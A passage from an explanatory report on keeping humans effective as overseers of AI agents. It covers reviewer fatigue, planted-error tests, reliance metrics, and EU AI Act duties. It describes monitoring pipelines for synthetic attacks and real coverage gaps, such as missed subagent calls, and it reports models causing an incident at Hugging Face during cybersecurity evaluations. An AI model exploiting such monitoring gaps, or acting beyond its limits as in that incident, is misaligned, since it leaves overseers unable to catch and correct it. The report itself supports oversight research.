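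Passi and Singh cite a case in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At 240 words a minute, reading that log takes about 30 minutes. Reading sixteen such logs would fill an eight-hour day and leave no time for checking, so a reviewer with a target of 40 a day would have to skim.

Time pressure may also make bad advice more harmful. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, time pressure did not significantly change how often the advice led people into errors, although there were few such cases to compare. But when the AI was wrong, time pressure seemed to draw people's answers closer to the AI's.

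*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends enforcing breaks, dividing long tasks into shifts worked by different people, and rotating people between tasks or between assisted and unassisted work. Regular unassisted work should also maintain the skills reviewers need to judge the AI. The paper does not test these proposals. Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies to watching a quiet display, so it can't be used to set shift lengths for people who read traces.

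A drawback of rotation is that a new reviewer doesn't know what the agent did an hour ago or which oddities colleagues have already explained. Where they can, teams should change reviewers between cases rather than during one, and they should allow time for a handover when a long task has to change hands.

### Separating the reviewer from the beneficiary

A developer who needs an agent's code by Friday has a reason to approve it, and so does a reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of cases closed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that reviewers not benefit from approval and that employers remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, but it offers no experiment on either recommendation.

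A reviewer from outside the project knows less about what the user meant than the user does, so they might reject a deletion that the user wanted, or accept a tidy report that answers the wrong question. One solution is for the user to write down the goal and the limits before the agent starts, and for the reviewer to judge the result against them. The user can explain what they meant but can't approve the result. For routine work that is easy to undo, this would probably take more effort than it saves.

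### A daily plan

Suppose a team of six reviews a company's customer-service agent. Four people do first reviews, and two settle disagreements between the first reviewers and an AI judge. The day's queue has 56 real conversations, some that the AI judge passed and some that it failed, and eight planted ones, half with an error and half without. At 15 minutes each, the 64 cases take four hours when split among the four first reviewers. If the first reviewers and the AI judge disagree on a third of the cases, each second reviewer gets about 11 of those, two cases on which they agreed, and one planted case with a deliberately wrong AI verdict. That takes three and a half hours.

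| Time | What the team does | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Reads new rulings on unclear cases | Judgement, informed by the tutor study |
| 09:15 | First reviewers judge four cases each without seeing the AI's verdict | Experiments on deciding first, with mixed results |
| | They cite evidence for each decision | Duolingo's before-and-after comparison |
| | Second reviewers start on disagreements as they arrive | Observational data from Meta |
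| 10:15 | Learns which cases were planted, then takes a break | Experiments on visual search for feedback; judgement for the number of cases and the break |
| 10:30 | Reviews a second block of four cases | Judgement for the length of the block |
| 13:00 | Reviews two more blocks, with a break and feedback after each | As above |
| 15:30 | Handles some customer requests without AI | Judgement |
| 16:15 | Discusses unclear cases and hears what earlier reviews changed | Judgement, informed by the tutor study |

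Reviewers swap between first and second review each week, and none has a bonus tied to the agent's success rate. Both rules are based on judgement. The service manager decides unclear cases, and each decision goes into the next morning's rulings.

If the queue grows to 100 cases, each first reviewer would have to review for more than six hours or spend less than ten minutes on each case. The team should keep spending 15 minutes per case, choose the 64 cases it has time for at random or by risk, and report the other 36 as unreviewed. The manager can then hire more reviewers or restrict what the agent handles.

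## Testing whether an oversight interface works

Even well-organised reviewers with a sensible display may catch no more errors than they would with a plain list of outputs. The most direct way to test an interface is to give people work that contains known errors and count how many they stop.

### Setting up the test

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to decide refund requests, and a reviewer must approve each decision before the shop pays any refund. The shop wants to know whether a new panel, which shows the order record and the refund rule the agent applied, helps reviewers catch wrong decisions.

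The team should first define the overseer's task exactly. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding whether to intervene, and intervening. A reviewer can succeed at the first three and fail at the last, for instance by noticing that a refund is too large but approving it because rejecting it requires a long form. The test therefore has to end with the action that would prevent the harm, in this case rejecting the refund.

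The errors should come from mistakes the agent has actually made, in roughly their usual proportions. If the agent mostly overlooks return deadlines, a test full of obvious errors, such as refunds for ten times the purchase price, will make any display look more effective than it is. Some errors should also be ones the panel doesn't show, since a display can draw attention away from everything else. Someone other than the panel's designer should choose the errors, and two experts should agree that each one is an error.

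The team then assigns reviewers at random to at least three groups. The first works without AI, from the customer's request and the shop's ordinary records. The second also sees the agent's decision, and the third sees the decision and the panel. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) shows why the first two groups are both needed as controls, through an experiment on judging the fat content of meals.

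| Who decided | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 46% |
| People with the AI's answer | 68% |
| People with the AI's answer and an explanation | 74% |
| The AI by itself | 75% |

A team that compared only the first and third rows would credit its explanations with 28 points, although the AI's answers alone brought 22 of them. People with explanations also did no better than the AI by itself. (The questions had two possible answers, so people without AI did no better than a coin toss. They may have known too little to correct the AI often.)

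Studies should report the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, because a single score can hide a change in how readily people accept answers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The gain came from people accepting more of the right advice, which doesn't help an overseer catch errors.

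Review time matters whenever there are more cases than reviewers can read. Suppose one refund in ten is wrong. A reviewer who takes two minutes per case and catches 60% of the errors will stop 1.8 errors an hour, while one who takes one minute and catches 50% will stop 3.

Finally, the people in the test should resemble the people who will do the work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Crowd workers can help a team discard weak designs cheaply, but the team should test the remaining design on its own reviewers, with their usual caseload.

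### Why trust and prediction are poor substitutes

One common shortcut is to ask reviewers whether they trust and like a panel, which is much easier than testing how well they do the real task with it. Another is a proxy task, in which people predict the AI's answer instead of doing the work the panel is meant to support. Buçinca and colleagues compared both shortcuts with performance on the real task.

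One kind of explanation showed four meals that the AI had identified as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions. In another, 65 people used the explanations while making their own judgements about the meals.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
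| Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| **Judging the meal** | | |
| Preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A designer relying on the prediction scores would have concluded that the displays were equally good. On the real task, people preferred the ingredient list and trusted it more, but they caught fewer of the AI's errors with it. People did prefer the better display in the prediction task, but because their preference reversed when the task changed, it is a poor guide to which display works better.

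Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the tasks demand different amounts of thought. People must study the AI's explanation to predict its decision, but when judging a meal they can skip the explanation and adopt the AI's answer.

Thinking aloud seems to remove this difference. When eleven other people talked through their decisions on the real task, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people in the prediction task had. A team should therefore have reviewers work silently while it measures catch rates, then interview them.

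Self-reports only partly reflect how people use an AI's advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more also agreed with its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425). But their reports accounted for only 18% of the variation in agreement, and people can agree with bad advice. Confidence ratings are no more reliable, since programmers in the coding study described earlier were almost as confident after missing a defect as after fixing one. Ratings are more useful for learning whether reviewers will open the panel, or what annoys them about it.

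### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers have not agreed on one measure of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 studies they examined used what they call the traditional view, measuring only whether the person accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Another ten used the appropriateness view, also accounting for what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer. The other two used the dominance view, measuring whether the AI's influence made the final decision better or worse.

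The appropriateness view needs a two-stage test. People answer alone, see the AI's answer and then answer again. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give formulas for the usual measures:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice / cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right answers kept / cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

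switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer / cases where the first answer differed from the AI's

agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's / all cases

Bo and colleagues combine RAIR and RSR into the appropriate reliance ratio, RAIR / (1 − RSR). The ratio is 1 when people follow right and wrong advice equally often. For numerical estimates, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the AI's number as a share of the distance between that number and their first estimate. Someone who first estimates 40, sees the AI's 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of 0.5.

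Suppose the shop's reviewers make 200 yes-or-no decisions, with these invented results:

| First answer | AI's answer | Cases | Final answer matches the AI's | Final answer differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 25 | 25 | 0 |

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 30/40 | 75% |
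| RSR | 10/25 | 40% |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 0.75/0.60 | 1.25 |
| Switch fraction | 45/65 | 69% |
| Agreement fraction | 180/200 | 90% |
| Catch rate | 10/50 | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 10/150 | 7% |

RSR is twice the catch rate because it leaves out the 25 errors that the reviewers would have made themselves. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of how people respond to disagreement, but it is misleading for an overseer, because a wrong refund costs the shop the same whether or not the reviewer would have made the same mistake.

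The word "overreliance" can also refer to different numbers, so anyone comparing two studies needs to check the denominators first. These reviewers accepted 40 of the AI's 50 wrong answers, or 80%. They gave up 15 of the 25 right answers that the AI contradicted, or 60%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same 15 by all 65 initial disagreements, which gives 23%.

Studies should report relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) together because a display can improve one while worsening the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led people to accept more correct advice than explanations that only listed features. However, people who saw examples kept fewer of their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation.

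A low score has two possible causes, which Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate. People may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or they may follow it in the wrong cases. In the example, reviewers ended up wrong in 25 of the 65 disagreements. They followed the AI 45 times, although it was right only 40 times. If they had chosen those 45 cases perfectly, they would have made only 5 mistakes, so the other 20 came from failing to tell good advice from bad. Telling these reviewers to trust the AI less would fix little. (This version compares them with a perfect reviewer. Guo and colleagues use a fairer benchmark, a rational person facing the same decision task.)

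The two-stage test may make an interface look safer than it is if the finished version will show the AI's answer immediately, because asking reviewers for a first answer is itself a form of cognitive forcing. The team should measure catch and false-alarm rates in the workflow reviewers will actually use, and keep the two-stage version for finding out why they make mistakes.

### How many people and errors

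A small test can easily miss a worthwhile improvement. For two groups of equal size in which each person faces one planted error, the number of people needed per group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the catch rates the team wants to tell apart. The 7.85 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Anthropic's testers blocked about 14% of the dangerous commands swapped into their permission prompts. To show that a new prompt raises this to 25%, a team would need

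n = 7.85 × (0.1204 + 0.1875) / 0.0121 ≈ 200

| Catch rates to tell apart | People per group |
|---|---|
| 14% and 20% | 612 |
| 14% and 25% | 200 |
| 14% and 40% | 42 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |

Testing each person on several errors reduces the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because how careful a reviewer is tends to affect all of their results. With m errors per person and a correlation of ρ between results from the same person, the total number of errors has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For six errors per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2, so each group needs 400 errors instead of 200, or about 67 people. Someone who catches the first error may also become suspicious and catch later ones that they would normally miss, so the team should also report the catch rate for the first error alone.

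A perfect score proves less than it appears to. If reviewers catch all 30 planted errors, the highest miss rate m that is still plausible (at 95% confidence) satisfies

(1 − m)³⁰ = 0.05

which gives an m of about 0.095. The reviewers could be missing almost one error in ten and have been lucky. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of errors. By that rule, showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 planted errors without a single miss.

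### Planted errors in daily work

A trial before launch cannot show how reviewers will use an interface after six months. Raees and Papangelis note that most studies measure one-off interactions, although people's reliance may change with experience. A team can plant errors in the normal queue and track the share that reviewers catch over time. Pistillo and colleagues describe a similar practice in US clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patient samples.

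The software must remove each planted case before it can have any effect, whatever the reviewer decides. The software should also record when in the session the case appeared, how many cases the reviewer had already judged and how long the decision took. A catch rate that falls within each session suggests fatigue, while one that falls from month to month may indicate complacency or a change in the work.

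Monthly catch rates are imprecise. Suppose the shop reviews 5,000 refunds a month and plants 50 errors, of which reviewers catch 40, or 80%. The true rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%, so a fall to 74% the next month may be due to chance. If six reviewers share the work, each sees only about eight planted errors a month, which is far too few to rank them.

Planting more errors makes the estimated catch rate more precise, but it also makes errors more frequent, and people are better at finding things that appear more often. If one in 1,000 real refunds is wrong and the shop adds one planted error per 100 cases, reviewers see errors about 11 times as often as they otherwise would. Their catch rate would probably fall if the planting stopped.

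Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors, which might all have round prices or customers with no earlier orders. They would then score well on the test but miss real errors. Pistillo and colleagues add that even suspecting a test may change how reviewers behave, so such tests probably overstate how well reviewers detect real errors.

A team can check whether reviewers recognise planted cases by occasionally asking them to pick out the plants from a mixed set. If reviewers do better than chance, the team should replace those plants, ideally with copies of real errors that reviewers missed. It can also have experts judge a random sample of real cases without seeing the reviewers' decisions. If reviewers caught 90% of the plants but only 60% of the real errors that the experts found, the plants are too easy or too recognisable.

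### Following an attack through the whole pipeline

When a monitor decides which cases people see, testing the reviewers alone leaves out most of the ways an error can get through. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), from a research centre on AI governance, recommends that AI companies report five things about the monitors that read their internal agents' transcripts:

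1. The share of model outputs that the company monitors, for each type of deployment.
2. The share of synthetic attacks (transcripts made to contain harmful actions) that the pipeline sends to a person.
3. The share of those attacks that the person escalates.
4. The time between an attack and its detection.
5. How closely the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. (GovAI asks companies to ensure this resemblance, since the second and third figures mean little without it.)

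According to GovAI, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how many of those attacks get through the later filters to a reviewer. The five-transcript exercise described earlier is a small exception.

The first three figures make it possible to estimate how many attacks the whole system catches. The numbers below are invented.

| Stage | Share that passes | Attacks left of 1,000 |
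|---|---|---|
| Agent's activity is monitored | 90% | 900 |
| Monitor flags the attack | 90% | 810 |
| Filters keep the flag and a person reads it | 80% | 648 |
| Person escalates it | 75% | 486 |

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.486

A perfect monitor would raise the total only from 49% to 54%, while reviewers who escalated 90% of the attacks they read would raise it to 58%. The team has to measure each share on the attacks that the previous stage passed on. If it tests its reviewers on obvious attacks but the filters mostly pass on subtle ones, multiplying the two results will overstate the total.

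Coverage is the easiest stage to overestimate, because attacks may be concentrated in unmonitored activity. If half of all attacks were in the 10% of activity that is unmonitored, the system would catch only 27% of attacks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes two real gaps. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed every call to a subagent, a helper that another agent starts. OpenAI's monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations in which its models caused an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

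Pistillo and colleagues would avoid the multiplication by planting flaws across all agent activity, monitored or not, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. This method captures dependencies between the stages but requires many planted flaws to show which stage failed. They would also keep timing until someone has fixed the problem, because stopping the agent in the OpenAI incident described earlier took much longer than detecting it.

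### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for

Some companies will have to show regulators that people can oversee their systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or biometric identification, but not every coding agent or chatbot. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. For certain biometric systems, two competent people must normally confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

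The law names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency to rely too much on the system's output. This is a modest standard, since teaching Skitka's students about automation bias reduced one kind of error but not the other. The article sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that other EU rules cover. The delay was partly because the European standards bodies had missed an August 2025 deadline for technical standards. The European Commission calls such standards voluntary but "decisive for legal certainty".

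Until they exist, providers have to decide for themselves what evidence to collect. The tests above could supply much of it:

| What overseers must be able to do | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect anomalies | Catch rates for each known type of failure |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Catch rates with and without the AI's answer on screen |
| Interpret the output correctly | Decisions on cases where a common misreading leads to the wrong answer |
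| Disregard or override the output | Share of recognised errors that reviewers actually override, with the false-alarm rate |
| Stop the system safely | Time from a planted fault to a safe halt |

No regulator has endorsed this list, and good results would not guarantee compliance. They would still be better evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate or a screenshot of a stop button. The provider should keep the test cases as well as the scores, so that an authority can judge whether the errors were realistic. It should also repeat the test whenever the model or the interface changes.
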